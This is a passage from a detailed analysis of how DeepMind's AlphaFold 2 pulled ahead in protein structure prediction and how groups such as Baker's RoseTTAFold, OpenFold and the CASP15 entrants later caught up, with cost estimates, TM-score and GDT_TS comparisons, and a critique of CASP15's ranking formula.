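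Training was cheap by comparison. At the time, renting 128 cores of the older TPU v2 cost about half a million dollars a year, or $15,000 for 11 days. If all six networks needed a full run, training them would have cost about $90,000 at that price. The Blopig post puts the cost of repeating DeepMind's training at between $25,000 and $200,000. A well-funded laboratory could have paid that much for a design it knew would work.

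The student guesses that DeepMind's total computing bill, including the failed experiments and tuning needed to find the design, came to several million dollars, more than even the best-funded academic groups in the field could spend. DeepMind has not published a figure, but the reasoning is plausible. A single full training run would take nine to 18 months on four GPUs, so a group with that hardware could complete one or two between one CASP and the next. DeepMind's training hardware could do in about a day what four GPUs would do in a month. Researchers can reduce the handicap by testing many ideas on smaller networks, but they are still less likely to consider designs that don't fit on their machines. Attention needs a lot of memory, and a TPU v3 board with eight cores had 128 gigabytes, while the largest GPU then in general use had 40.

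The cost of making predictions looked like a second barrier. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaFold 2 needed between five and 40 GPUs for hours to days, depending on the protein. AlQuraishi was baffled, since nothing he knew of the design required so much, unless the team was starting each prediction from several random seeds. This guess was close, because the repeated sampling of alignments in CASP14 multiplied the work by eight. Five networks with eight runs each would also account for the figure of 40 GPUs, though DeepMind has not confirmed this. Jumper and colleagues give the following times for one network on one GPU:

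| Length of protein | With repeated sampling, as in CASP14 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 256 residues | 4.8 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 384 residues | 9.2 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 2,500 residues | 18 hours | 2.1 hours |

These times are for the released code, which is notably faster than the version that competed. Very long proteins also need more memory than one GPU has. But the heavy computation that puzzled AlQuraishi came mostly from a step the team could drop, and it would not have kept anyone else from using the same design.

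CASP's organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, write that it is unclear whether DeepMind used more computing than a normal academic group could get. The figures above suggest that a single training run needed more than leading groups had in their own laboratories, but no more than they could rent. Baker's laboratory trained RoseTTAFold on modest hardware within months, so computing was probably not the main obstacle to building such a system. Computing remains a good explanation for why DeepMind could search through designs faster. AlQuraishi likewise thought that AlphaFold 1's final ideas were simple, but that the team would probably not have found them without the means to try many others.

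### A stable team

AlQuraishi gives most weight to the people involved, arguing that a different team, even inside DeepMind, would probably have had a different result. A single case is not enough to test this claim, but it is a useful caution against crediting the result to DeepMind as an organization.

His next factor is organisation. Researchers at DeepMind had few administrative duties, had mastered at least one discipline and stayed in the same job for years. University laboratories exist partly to train students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the work and then, rightly, leave. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) mentions that some participants had been coming to CASP for almost three decades. These veterans gave the field more continuity than the students who wrote much of the code.

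Young academics also need papers with their own name first, so spending two years on one component of someone else's system can hurt their careers. AlphaFold 2's CASP14 abstract, by contrast, has 18 joint first authors, and its acknowledgements list 20 colleagues who contributed and three more who managed the project. The abstract on Baker's main structure prediction entry has eight authors, and at least six of them also worked on the group's entries in other categories.

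In 2018, DeepMind's team had about ten researchers, and its lead was already unusually large by CASP's standards. Two years later, both the team and the lead were much larger. This fits the organisational explanation, but the team had also completely changed its method, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a larger team from the effect of the new method.

A university laboratory built RoseTTAFold without struggling for years, which is evidence that building such a network does not require a large professional team. A stable team seems more important for the earlier stage, when most experiments fail and nobody knows which will succeed. By Jumper's standards, being wrong nine times out of ten is a good record. A salaried team can absorb that many failures, but a doctoral student may be left without a thesis.

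Such a team has disadvantages too. AlQuraishi calls DeepMind's approach "fast and focused" and thinks it suits problems where the question is already well defined, which are rare in biology. He also suspects that ten years of slower work in many laboratories would have produced a wider range of published ideas, some useful for other problems, though he would not give up AlphaFold 2 to have them.

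### Many small groups and a two-year clock

Kryshtafovych and colleagues judge that the other CASP participants together had far more people and computing than DeepMind, but divided them among many competing groups. In CASP14, 97 groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods. If each group had only the four GPUs that Baker's and Zhang's groups reported, they would have had 388 in total, compared with the equivalent of 100 to 200 in DeepMind's training run. The true totals are unknown, because DeepMind probably had more machines for its experiments and many of the other groups did not train large networks. The organisers blame funding systems, especially in the United States, for encouraging work on this small scale, and want funders to reconsider.

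Small groups could have made up for some of this by sharing results quickly instead of guarding them between rounds. Machine learning researchers typically share new results every few months, according to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. If groups shared results every three months, they could build on one another's work eight times in the two years between CASP rounds, instead of once. DeepMind's researchers could presumably share results with one another all the time.

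AlQuraishi's main example is that nobody combined Xu's predicted distances with Zhang's folding program. Together, the two might have rivalled AlphaFold 1 in 2018. He thought that without DeepMind, the field might not have seen the benefit of combining them until CASP14.

CASP14 gave a rough test of this argument. By then, Baker's and Zhang's groups had combined predicted distances with their own folding programs. They outperformed AlphaFold 1, as AlQuraishi's reasoning implies, but the runner-up was about 26 points behind AlphaFold 2 on the hardest targets. Earlier sharing might therefore have erased DeepMind's lead in 2018, but it would have erased the 2020 lead only if it had also led the field to a new design sooner.

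The leading groups had spent much of those two years catching up with AlphaFold 1. Baker's trRosetta beat it with a smaller network, and Zhang's group used a similar sequence of steps. In both, a network predicted the geometry of residue pairs and a separate program then folded the chain. DeepMind had already given up on this approach and had no reason to tell the other top-ranked groups, which were all still improving it. Jumper told *Nature*, in a report reprinted as Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, that the team had tried to build on AlphaFold 1 and "eventually hit the wall".

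The secrecy was only partial. Xu posted a paper on distance prediction shortly before the CASP13 results, and Baker's group published trRosetta between CASP13 and CASP14. DeepMind gave two talks in 2018 that were detailed enough for many groups to start reproducing AlphaFold 1 immediately. It was far less open in 2020, when AlQuraishi complained that its presentation was "almost entirely devoid of detail". Kryshtafovych and colleagues agree that DeepMind fell short of what CASP expects.

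Missing details do not seem to have been the main obstacle. DeepMind took many months to publish the full paper on AlphaFold 1 and never released usable code. The organisers say there was no code release, while the Blopig post describes a release that lacked the part that prepares the network's input. Members of the Oxford group tried to recreate that part from the written description but could not get meaningful results. Other groups still surpassed AlphaFold 1 within two years. Baker's laboratory later got close to AlphaFold 2 by exploring "related ideas" of its own, before DeepMind had published a full description. In both cases, competitors gained a great deal from learning which direction worked.

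### Research engineers

In 2018, AlQuraishi also pointed out that university laboratories had almost no research engineers (professional programmers with salaries that could compete with industry's), although training large networks is largely a software problem.

In DeepMind's account of the 2020 contest, Jumper and colleagues describe what such engineering involved, including automated tests of individual components and a daily test of the whole system. The daily test checked for losses of accuracy, because a programming error in a neural network often does not stop the program. It may only make every prediction slightly worse, and a team that does not measure accuracy regularly can take weeks to notice. The team checked each prediction with the same set of charts and could deploy a new version during the contest, as it did to fix the failure on very long chains. With RGN in CASP13, by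 contrast, AlQuraishi discovered only when the contest began that CASP's software would not accept his files.

A lack of engineers should slow imitation, particularly of the parts that are tedious to get right, and there is some evidence that it did. RoseTTAFold quickly approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not equal it. AlQuraishi's laboratory and its partners in the OpenFold project faithfully retrained AlphaFold 2's design only later, even though they had DeepMind's paper and code to work from. Engineers therefore help explain the last part of DeepMind's lead in accuracy better than they explain the new design.

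### The missing drug companies

Drug companies had money, chemists and an obvious use for protein structures. Some owned private collections of crystal structures that rivalled or exceeded the public archive for certain protein families. Yet AlQuraishi, who knew people across the industry, saw no sign in 2018 that any drug company had a serious prediction method. He attacked the companies for spending almost nothing on the problem and for confining their research to individual drug programmes. He thought this narrow focus also drove away talented machine learning researchers, who could do fundamental work at technology companies instead.

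His later analysis makes the companies' choice look less foolish. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that accurate prediction would probably not change drug discovery in the short term. Most of the cost of a new drug comes in later stages, such as testing. Designing a small-molecule drug also often requires predictions with errors below 1 Å and the shape of the protein with the drug attached. AlphaFold 2 could not reliably provide either. He still thought the companies should have invested, but to build a research staff rather than for immediate returns.

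By the time of CASP14, the companies probably lacked people with the right skills as well as interest. If they had lacked only interest, they should have caught up soon after CASP14 showed what was possible, but the first close imitation came from a university. Their absence also cannot explain why academic groups that had worked on the problem for decades did not find the answer.

### Machine learning skill and the other technology companies

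Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit DeepMind with unparalleled expertise in deep learning. They say AlphaFold 1 directly extended ideas from the CASP community, while AlphaFold 2 rested on DeepMind's own insights. Xu likewise told *Nature* that AlphaFold 1's approach was broadly like that of other teams.

The change from convolutions to attention best shows the value of this expertise. A convolution combines neighbouring cells first, which suits photographs. Residues that touch in a folded protein may be hundreds of places apart on the chain, so a convolutional network must pass information through many layers to connect them. In its CASP14 abstract, DeepMind says it developed a new design because existing ones gave too much weight to residues near each other on the chain. Attention was public knowledge, but it took people who worked with such networks every day to see that the field's standard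 tool was a poor fit and to build a replacement.

Knowledge of proteins also mattered. AlQuraishi concluded from the learned reference state in AlphaFold 1 that the team understood the older literature on energy functions. But by his account, structure prediction had become mostly a machine learning problem by the late 2010s, which favoured a laboratory like DeepMind.

If skill in design was the scarce resource, other groups should be able to copy a design quickly once it is known, because competent researchers can adopt an architecture they would not have invented. Of all the explanations, this one best fits how quickly Baker's laboratory responded. It also fits the modest progress of other groups before CASP14, when about half of the teams mentioned deep learning in their abstracts but mostly used it in the established way.

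Being a large technology company was evidently not enough to match AlphaFold 2. Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent also entered CASP14, as Scientific American reports. Both had large computers, professional engineers and experience in machine learning, but neither came near AlphaFold 2, and on the difficult targets the entries ranked just behind it came from university groups. Tencent's was a serious entry, since many competitors submitted its server's model of one target.

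DeepMind may have differed from other groups in how much effort it gave to this one problem. Bouatta and colleagues point out that structure prediction resembles the games on which DeepMind had made its name, because it has an enormous number of possible answers, a clear score and a large body of data. AlQuaraishi adds that the company favours projects with a public ranking and a chance of wide attention, and CASP offered both. DeepMind worked on the problem for about four years. Although it had won in 2018, it started again with a different approach when its first one stopped improving. Nobody has published comparable figures for the staff and computing that Microsoft and Tencent assigned to CASP14, so it is unclear from their results whether they lacked the skill or had committed less to the problem.

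## How close did RoseTTAFold come before DeepMind published its method?

Five and a half months after the CASP14 conference, David Baker's laboratory was running a much-improved program, RoseTTAFold, in public blind tests. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method two months later. On the CASP14 targets, RoseTTAFold closed between a quarter and half of the gap between AlphaFold 2 and earlier programs, depending on which earlier program is the baseline. Its models were good enough to solve crystal structures that older models could not, but they were well short of AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

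### How trRosetta overtook AlphaFold 1

Baker's laboratory had caught up with DeepMind once before. DeepMind's full paper on AlphaFold 1, *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), came out in *Nature* almost 14 months after CASP13. By then the laboratory and Jianyi Yang of Nankai University in China had posted a better program, trRosetta, which they described on 18 November 2019 in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted inter-residue orientations* (Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2019).

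trRosetta took its outline from AlphaFold 1 and Jinbo Xu's RaptorX. A convolutional network predicted the distances between residues, and a separate step adjusted the chain to fit them. The main addition was orientation. Two residues 6 Å apart may face each other or point in opposite directions, so trRosetta also predicted five angles for each pair. Together with the distance, these fix the position of one residue's backbone relative to the other's.

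The team reported its results as TM-scores, a measure that Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick devised:

TM-score = (1 / L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (d_i / d_0)²)

L is the number of residues in the measured structure, and d_i is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of residue i. The constant d_0 grows with the protein's length, from about 3.7 Å for 100 residues to 6.4 Å for 300. In a protein of 100 residues, a residue 3.7 Å off gets half credit and a residue 11 Å off gets a tenth. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right.

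In the journal version, Yang and colleagues (2020) give these averages for the 31 free modelling targets of CASP13:

| Program | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| Zhang's server, the best automatic entry in 2018 | 0.491 |
| trRosetta's basic network, distances only | 0.537 |
| AlphaFold 1 | 0.587 |
| trRosetta's final network, distances only | 0.592 |
| trRosetta's final network, distances and orientations | 0.625 |

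The basic network closely imitated the CASP13 methods and closed about half of the gap between Zhang's server and AlphaFold 1. The rest of the improvement came from the team's own ideas. Besides using the orientations, they trained on random samples of each alignment, made the network deeper, and built several alignments per protein, keeping the one that gave the most confident prediction.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this test was not blind and that they had more sequences to search than the 2018 competitors. CASP14 provided a blind test. According to Yang Lab's *trRosetta News*, Baker's main entry, based on trRosetta, came second to AlphaFold 2 among the groups that could adjust their predictions by hand. Servers from Baker's and Yang's laboratories both finished in the top ten. These results were part of a wider advance. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that other groups outperformed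 AlphaFold 1 and that automatic servers matched the best results of 2018. Yang and colleagues had also released trRosetta's code and trained network, so others could build on it in a way they could not with AlphaFold 1.

### What DeepMind disclosed after CASP14

DeepMind revealed far less about its method in its CASP14 talk than at CASP13, where its researchers had answered questions freely at a poster session. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi saw no need for DeepMind to withhold details, since it would get its prestigious paper anyway, and he warned that it could lose the field's goodwill by doing so. He urged the company to post a preprint.

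An expert could still learn a good deal from the talk. AlQuraishi correctly identified the direct use of the alignment, end-to-end training and a final stage that refined atoms in three dimensions. He estimated about ten refinement steps, and there were eight. But he could not tell how the network got from distances to coordinates. He also ranked the parts by importance, but warned that he might have both the order and the details wrong.

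Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) made a similar complaint in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network*, which Baker's group posted on 15 June 2021. They wrote that the "relatively little information" at the meeting had led people to ask if and when scientists would get the method. They also wondered whether anyone outside a leading deep learning company could reach such accuracy. The final version in *Science*, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, is more politely worded and describes scientists as "eager to learn details".

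| Date | Event | Months after CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November to 4 December 2020 | CASP14 conference | 0 |
| 15 May 2021 | RoseTTAFold enters continuous blind testing | 5.5 |
| 15 June 2021 | Baker's group posts its preprint | 6.5 |
| 15 July 2021 | *Science* publishes RoseTTAFold and *Nature* publishes AlphaFold 2 | 7.5 |

On publication day, UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* announced that the university's team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance and, unlike DeepMind, had already made its method freely available. But DeepMind released its code with its paper that same day. More than 140 research teams had already downloaded the university's program, and the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021) reports that scientists had submitted over 4,500 proteins to its web server in a month.

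DeepMind took seven and a half months to publish in full, about half as long as it had taken with AlphaFold 1, and this time other groups could run the system. The complaint is fair for those months. CASP works partly because competitors explain their methods at the conference, and groups that wanted to use or check AlphaFold 2 in early 2021 could not.

### Five hints

Baek and colleagues list five advances that they took from DeepMind's presentation:

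1. The network starts from the alignment itself and not from coupling statistics calculated from it.
2. Attention replaces convolution.
3. Two "tracks", one for the sequences and one for the map of distances between residues, repeatedly exchange information.
4. A rotation-aware network refines the coordinates of the atoms directly.
5. Training adjusts the whole network together, from the sequences to the final structure.

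The list outlines AlphaFold 2's design but omits the triangle operations, the FAPE loss, recycling and self-distillation, all of which DeepMind described in its own paper. It also does not specify how the two tracks should exchange information, and the group tried many ways of doing this. The first result was a two-track network considerably more accurate than trRosetta.

### The third track

The group then added a third track of its own design, which holds the coordinates of the protein's backbone. All three tracks exchange information throughout the main part of the network. If the emerging structure places residues 12 and 87 side by side, for example, the third track can pass this to the other two, which can use it to pick out related evidence in the distances and sequences they are still processing. In AlphaFold 2, by contrast, the structure module starts only after the Evoformer has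 finished.

Baek and colleagues present this as an advantage of their design. Their evidence is that the three-track network did better than their two-track one when both had the same training data and similar attention layers. But AlphaFold 2 did better still without a third track. It also lets the structure influence the earlier stages in another way, by recycling the finished structure back to the start.

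Baker's group came close to discovering recycling independently. It tried feeding predicted structures back into the network as templates and giving the network different random samples of the alignment. Some of the resulting models were more accurate, but the program's error estimates could not consistently identify them, so the group kept to a single pass.

The group did not have enough memory to train the network on whole large proteins, so it trained on two separate segments at a time, with 260 residues in total. To predict a full protein, the group ran the network on many such pairs of segments and averaged the results. This was more accurate than predicting the whole chain at once, perhaps because the network could use the most relevant sequences for each region. Limited memory also meant that the network could use only the top 1,000 sequences of an alignment, although some alignments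 had more than 10,000.

RoseTTAFold came in two versions. One was trained end to end and produced the backbone directly. The other passed the predicted distances and orientations to PyRosetta, a version of Baker's older modelling software, which built the structure in a separate step. The PyRosetta version was more accurate, so RoseTTAFold's best results still depended on a separate folding step, which AlphaFold 2 had eliminated. Baek and colleagues attributed the end-to-end version's lower accuracy to incomplete training, again because of limited memory, and to its lack of side chains. They expected it to become at least as accurate once they had fixed both problems.

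### The score on the CASP14 targets

Baek and colleagues chart average TM-scores for the CASP14 targets, with RoseTTAFold clearly above every earlier program they tested and below AlphaFold 2. Later studies supply figures. Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues (2022), in *ColabFold*, ran both released programs on 91 domains and got averages of 0.754 for RoseTTAFold and 0.888 for AlphaFold 2. The scores of two servers from the contest come from *FALCON2*, a paper on another prediction server, and the score of the original trRosetta comes from *Improved Protein Structure Prediction Using a New Multi‐Scale Network and Homologous Templates*. The share of the gap that RoseTTAFold closed is:

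share closed = (RoseTTAFold − earlier program) / (AlphaFold 2 − earlier program)

| Earlier program | Its average TM-score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| trRosetta | 0.635 | 0.119 / 0.253 = 47% |
| Baker's CASP14 server | 0.655 | 0.099 / 0.233 = 42% |
| Zhang's CASP14 server | 0.706 | 0.048 / 0.182 = 26% |

The first two rows show how much Baker's laboratory improved on its own starting point, and the last shows how much it improved on the best automatic prediction. The most natural baseline would be Baker's hand-adjusted entry, the runner-up in CASP14, but these studies don't include its average. That entry ranked above both servers, so the share measured from it was probably a quarter or less.

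Other runs of RoseTTAFold agree closely. *Improving protein structure prediction using templates and sequence embedding* reports an average of 0.744, and *LightRoseTTA* reports 0.751, with a GDT_TS of 70.1 compared with an average of 88.0 for AlphaFold 2's first-choice models in the contest. A typical RoseTTAFold model thus had the right overall fold but fell well short of the organisers' threshold of 90.

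These comparisons have biases in both directions. Baker's group compared several designs on proteins whose structures were already known, so the winning design may suit these targets unusually well. DeepMind had made its AlphaFold 2 predictions without seeing the structures. On the other hand, Mirdita and colleagues ran RoseTTAFold without templates and with a faster sequence search than usual, which may have lowered its scores. The missing templates can't explain the whole gap, because it was wider on the free modelling targets, where templates help least. On those, RoseTTAFold scored 0.62 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.79.

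### Blind tests and crystal structures

The group tested RoseTTAFold blind through CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation), which sends servers the sequences of newly solved proteins all year round. The preprint reports results for 28 medium and hard targets, and the final paper has 69, up to 19 June 2021. RoseTTAFold had the best average score of all the servers in the test, including the widely used SWISS-MODEL and the laboratory's own earlier server, Robetta.

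This rules out the possibility that RoseTTAFold worked only on proteins its makers had already seen. It does not show how close RoseTTAFold came to AlphaFold 2, because AlphaFold 2 was not taking part. CAMEO's targets are also easier than CASP's, and Yang and colleagues note that even a "hard" CAMEO target may have a close relative of known structure.

RoseTTAFold's models had practical value in crystallography. They were used to solve four protein structures from X-ray data that had resisted earlier attempts at molecular replacement, the technique that uses a model of the protein to recover the missing phases. The proteins were a cattle enzyme, a bacterial enzyme, a protein from the surface of a bacterium and a protein that a fungus secretes. Neither known structures of related proteins nor trRosetta's models had worked for any of the four.

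For the bacterial surface protein, RoseTTAFold's model was much closer to the true structure than the only relative in the archive, a distant one that covered 38% of the chain. In the first of the protein's two domains, 54 of the relative's alpha carbons could be aligned to within 3 Å of the true structure, with an RMSD of 1.69 Å. For RoseTTAFold's model, 95 could be aligned, with an RMSD of 0.98 Å. The second domain had no known relative. So RoseTTAFold was accurate enough to be useful to crystallographers, even though AlphaFold 2 was much more accurate on average.

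RoseTTAFold was ahead in one respect because it could also predict how two different proteins fit together. It could take both as input because the group had trained it on separate segments of a chain. Many of its models of known complexes with two or three chains had TM-scores above 0.8, although it had trained only on single proteins. Mirdita and colleagues point out that DeepMind first released AlphaFold 2 without a way to model complexes, although users soon found that similar tricks worked with AlphaFold 2.

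### Hardware and the remaining gap

RoseTTAFold could run on a gaming computer. After about an hour and a half of searching for sequences and templates, the end-to-end version took around ten minutes on one RTX 2080 graphics card to predict the structure of a protein with fewer than 400 residues. The PyRosetta version took five minutes on the card and an hour on 15 CPU cores. For longer proteins, the end-to-end version needed a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while the PyRosetta version needed only eight.

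Microsoft helped fund the laboratory and provided computing time on its Azure cloud service. Six people developed the network, according to the preprint, which was a small team by DeepMind's standards.

Baek and colleagues suggest three reasons why RoseTTAFold remained behind. Their hardware limited the size of the networks they could try, DeepMind may have used a better architecture or loss, and DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction. The GPU time turned out to be a poor explanation, because DeepMind's repeated sampling had added little accuracy. The suggestion of a better architecture or loss does not appear in the June preprint, but it looks stronger in hindsight, since DeepMind's paper contained a new loss and several operations that the talk had not made clear. Network size is also a plausible explanation, but the published tests cannot separate its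 effect from that of the architecture or loss, because the group never trained a larger version of its own design for comparison.

### How much the outline helped

Baker's group learned at the same conference that the goal was reachable and roughly how to reach it, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Because of what it learned, the group replaced its convolutional network with attention on raw alignments within months.

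Some progress would have come without DeepMind's talk. Yang's laboratory continued to develop trRosetta and had entered an early version of its successor, trRosettaX, in CASP14, so the basic design came before the talk. The finished trRosettaX averaged 0.693 on the CASP14 targets, 0.058 more than trRosetta, while RoseTTAFold gained 0.119 over trRosetta. More work on the older approach could therefore deliver about half as much improvement as RoseTTAFold did, though the comparison favors trRosettaX because it used templates.

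DeepMind's outline helped less with the second half of the gap. In 2019, copying the CASP13 methods had also closed about half of the gap to AlphaFold 1, and the team's own ideas then took trRosetta past it. In 2021, the third track improved RoseTTAFold, but AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead than AlphaFold 1 had been.

By simple extrapolation, a group with only the outline of DeepMind's method would have matched AlphaFold 2 about 13 to 21 months after CASP14. RoseTTAFold gained 0.099 over Baker's CASP14 server, or 0.048 over Zhang's, in the five and a half months before public testing began. At those rates, gaining the remaining 0.134 would have taken another seven or 15 months. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the last improvements tend to be the hardest. It could not be tested, because from 15 July 2021 every group could read DeepMind's full method and run its code.

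## When did other groups match AlphaFold 2 on single proteins?

Anyone with a suitable computer could match AlphaFold 2 from 15 July 2021, when DeepMind released the program for others to run. Groups training a comparable network themselves took until mid-2022, even though they had DeepMind's paper and code. In CASP15, the 2022 round, several groups outperformed the standard version of AlphaFold 2, mostly by building on it. There is much less evidence that anyone has equalled it with a different design.

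### Running the released program

DeepMind published the trained weights and the code that runs the network, but not the training code. To use the full system, a laboratory had to install more than two terabytes of sequence and structure databases. The licence on the weights barred commercial use until January 2022.

ColabFold, first released in August 2021, removed most of the practical difficulty of using AlphaFold 2. It runs AlphaFold 2's own weights from a web browser on computers that Google provides for free, and it sends the slow search for related sequences to a shared server. Its developers, Mirdita and colleagues, report that their search is 40 to 60 times faster than the original.

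The faster search did not make the predictions worse. CASP15 included both versions as controls, and ColabFold's median GDT_TS was 86.7, compared with 85.9 for DeepMind's version (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023, *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*).

For users, then, the lead ended seven and a half months after the CASP14 conference because DeepMind chose to end it. That date doesn't show how long other groups would have needed to build a comparable system.

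### Retraining the published design

A group that wanted to train AlphaFold 2 from scratch had to write the missing training code, reassemble the training data and pay for the computing. Three teams released trained copies in the summer of 2022. AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University and its partners released OpenFold's weights in June. The Chinese internet company Baidu released HelixFold in July, and the Beijing company DP Technology released Uni-Fold in August.

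All three teams reported about the same accuracy as AlphaFold 2. On the CASP15 domains, for example, OpenFold's average GDT_TS was within about one point of AlphaFold 2's. Two of the teams also reported faster training. Baidu says a full training run takes about 11 days for AlphaFold 2 or OpenFold and 7.5 days for HelixFold, or 5.3 days if several processors share the work on each protein. DP Technology reports that Uni-Fold trains about 2.2 times as fast as AlphaFold 2 on similar hardware.

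The copies appeared 11 to 13 months after DeepMind's paper and about 19 to 20 months after CASP14. Extrapolating from RoseTTAFold's progress suggested that a group with only the outline from DeepMind's talk would need 13 to 21 months. Teams with the full paper and the code took about as long, which suggests that the extrapolation was too optimistic, though these teams had little reason to hurry because the original weights were free and a copy would be no more accurate. Retraining mainly appealed to companies that needed a commercial licence and to researchers who wanted to change the network or study how it learns. So 19 months is better treated as an upper limit on how long the engineering takes.

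### Different designs

Baker's laboratory entered a new version of its three-track network, RoseTTAFold2, in CASP15. In May 2023, Minkyung Baek and others from the laboratory reported that it was as accurate as AlphaFold 2 on single proteins, although it used neither IPA nor triangle attention. This agrees with DeepMind's ablations, in which AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy without either one.

RoseTTAFold2 ran without DeepMind's code or weights, but it was less independent of AlphaFold 2 than its architecture suggests. Its developers adopted the FAPE loss and recycling from DeepMind's paper, and they trained it partly on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted.

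Two other groups, Meta and the start-up HeliXon, dropped the alignment. They used protein language models, which are networks trained to restore hidden residues in protein sequences. These models can work from the target's sequence alone, without a database search. Meta's ESMFold and HeliXon's OmegaFold both appeared in July 2022.

ESMFold's main advantage is speed. Its structure calculation is several times faster than AlphaFold 2's, and it saves more time by skipping the search for related sequences. But it is less accurate, with an average TM-score of 0.68 in Meta's own test on CASP14 targets, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. OmegaFold's developers reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's on recently released structures, but these are usually easier to predict than CASP targets.

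At CASP15, language models did not outperform alignment-based methods on proteins with few known relatives, where they had seemed most promising because an alignment contains little information. Simpkin and colleagues ordered the targets by alignment depth and compared two language-model entries, ESMFold and EMBER3D, with the best methods that use alignments. The language models were nearly as good when alignments were deep but fell further behind as the alignments became thinner, perhaps because a language model also needs to have seen relatives of a protein during training. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that a successor, ESMFold2, has produced a large open atlas of predicted structures.

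### CASP15: a crowded top

DeepMind did not compete in CASP15. The organisers dropped the separate contests for targets with and without a template because AlphaFold 2 had done almost as well on hard targets as on easy ones. In CASP15, 132 groups submitted models of single chains. The assessors divided 77 targets into 112 evaluation units, excluded three whose experimental data were too blurred, and ranked the 118 groups that had attempted at least ten units.

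No group dominated. PEZYFoldings, an entry from the Japanese chip designer PEZY Computing, came first, followed by UM-TBM from the University of Michigan and Yang-Server from Jianyi Yang's laboratory. The second and third entries were automatic servers, the first time servers had taken two of the top three places in any CASP category.

Most of the leading groups used AlphaFold 2 and put their effort into what went into it and what they did with the results. They searched more databases for related sequences, built several alignments for each protein, ran the network on each one and chose among the resulting structures. Some combined AlphaFold 2 with their own older programs:

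- UM-TBM used AlphaFold 2's predictions to guide I-TASSER, which, as Wuyun, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, cuts fragments from known structures and reassembles them in a simulation.
- Yang-Server chose between models from AlphaFold 2 and models from trRosettaX2, a successor to trRosetta.

According to Simpkin and colleagues, the best method entirely independent of AlphaFold 2 was RoseTTAFold2, which ranked 28th. The best pure language-model entry, ESMFold, ranked 74th.

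### Why 28th place may be close to first

The CASP15 ranking combined ten measures. For each unit, the assessors converted every measure to a z-score and calculated:

S = 1/16 (Z_LDDT + Z_CAD + Z_SG + Z_sidechain) + 1/12 (Z_clash + Z_backbone + Z_DipDiff) + 1/4 (Z_GDT_HA + Z_ASE + Z_reLLG)

The first bracket covers each residue's surroundings and the side chains, and the second covers clashes between atoms and the geometry of the backbone. The third contains GDT_HA (the high-accuracy version of the main score), the accuracy of a group's own error estimates (ASE), and a measure of how useful the model would be for molecular replacement (reLLG). Each of these three has a weight of 0.25, a fifth of the total, so a group could rise in the ranking by estimating its errors better, without predicting better structures. A group that scored one standard deviation above average on ASE for all 109 units,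 and average on everything else, would collect 109 × 0.25, or about 27 points.

The ranking also magnifies small differences when most groups run the same program, because z-scores measure distance from the average in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a GDT_HA 1 point above average gets the same z-score as one 10 points above average when the standard deviation is 20. In CASP15 the spread varied widely from target to target, but it was small for many evaluation units.

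Ranks changed considerably when the assessors instead counted how often each group had produced the best model. ShanghaiTech, 31st in the main ranking, rose to fourth. Groups lost points for units they skipped. ESMFold has scores for only 93 of the 109 units, so some of the gap between it and the leaders comes from the other 16.

The absolute scores of each group's first-choice models give a better idea of the distances:

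| Method | Median GDT_TS | Units scoring at least 90 | Units scoring at least 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZYFoldings | 89.7 | 53 of 107 | 101 of 107 |
| Yang | 89.3 | 51 of 108 | 105 of 108 |
| UM-TBM | 87.4 | 46 of 109 | 105 of 109 |
| ColabFold | 86.7 | 42 of 109 | 93 of 109 |
| AlphaFold 2, standard version | 85.9 | 38 of 109 | 93 of 109 |
| ESMFold | 77.7 | 19 of 93 | 72 of 93 |

(Yang is a separate entry from Yang-Server. Simpkin and colleagues take a score of 45 to mean that the overall fold is right.)

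The winner, PEZYFoldings, had a median only 3.8 points above that of the standard AlphaFold 2, and even ESMFold's median was only about 12 points below PEZYFoldings'. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had beaten the next best team by about 26 points on the hardest class of targets.

RoseTTAFold2's twenty-eighth place is consistent with its developers' claim that they had matched AlphaFold 2, but it is weak evidence for that claim. Every group ranked above RoseTTAFold2 used AlphaFold 2 in some way, and many had improved on it with better alignments and model selection, so a network exactly as good as the standard AlphaFold 2 could have finished behind all of them.

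### Where the CASP15 leaders gained their advantage

The best groups differed from standard AlphaFold 2 mainly on a few hard targets. The standard version got the overall fold wrong on 16 of 109 units, while UM-TBM got it wrong on four. Simpkin and colleagues found 18 units on which most groups scored below 50. Seventeen of these were free modelling targets, and seven came from viruses, whose proteins evolve so fast that their relatives are hard to recognise. Only six of the other 91 units were viral.

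On some of these targets, a group could succeed by finding sequences that others had missed. T1130, an aphid protein, had no known relatives in the main public databases. A few groups still predicted it well, apparently because they had found related sequences in the supplementary files of a research paper or in databases that others had not searched. The released AlphaFold 2 can use such sequences, so success on T1130 is evidence of skill in using the network rather than of a better network.

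Other failures had less to do with prediction methods. T1122 is a virus protein whose copies pack very tightly into stable crystals. The first 30 residues of each copy lie against neighbouring copies instead of their own chain, and a program given only a single chain has no information about those neighbours. The best first-choice model of T1122 scored 39.

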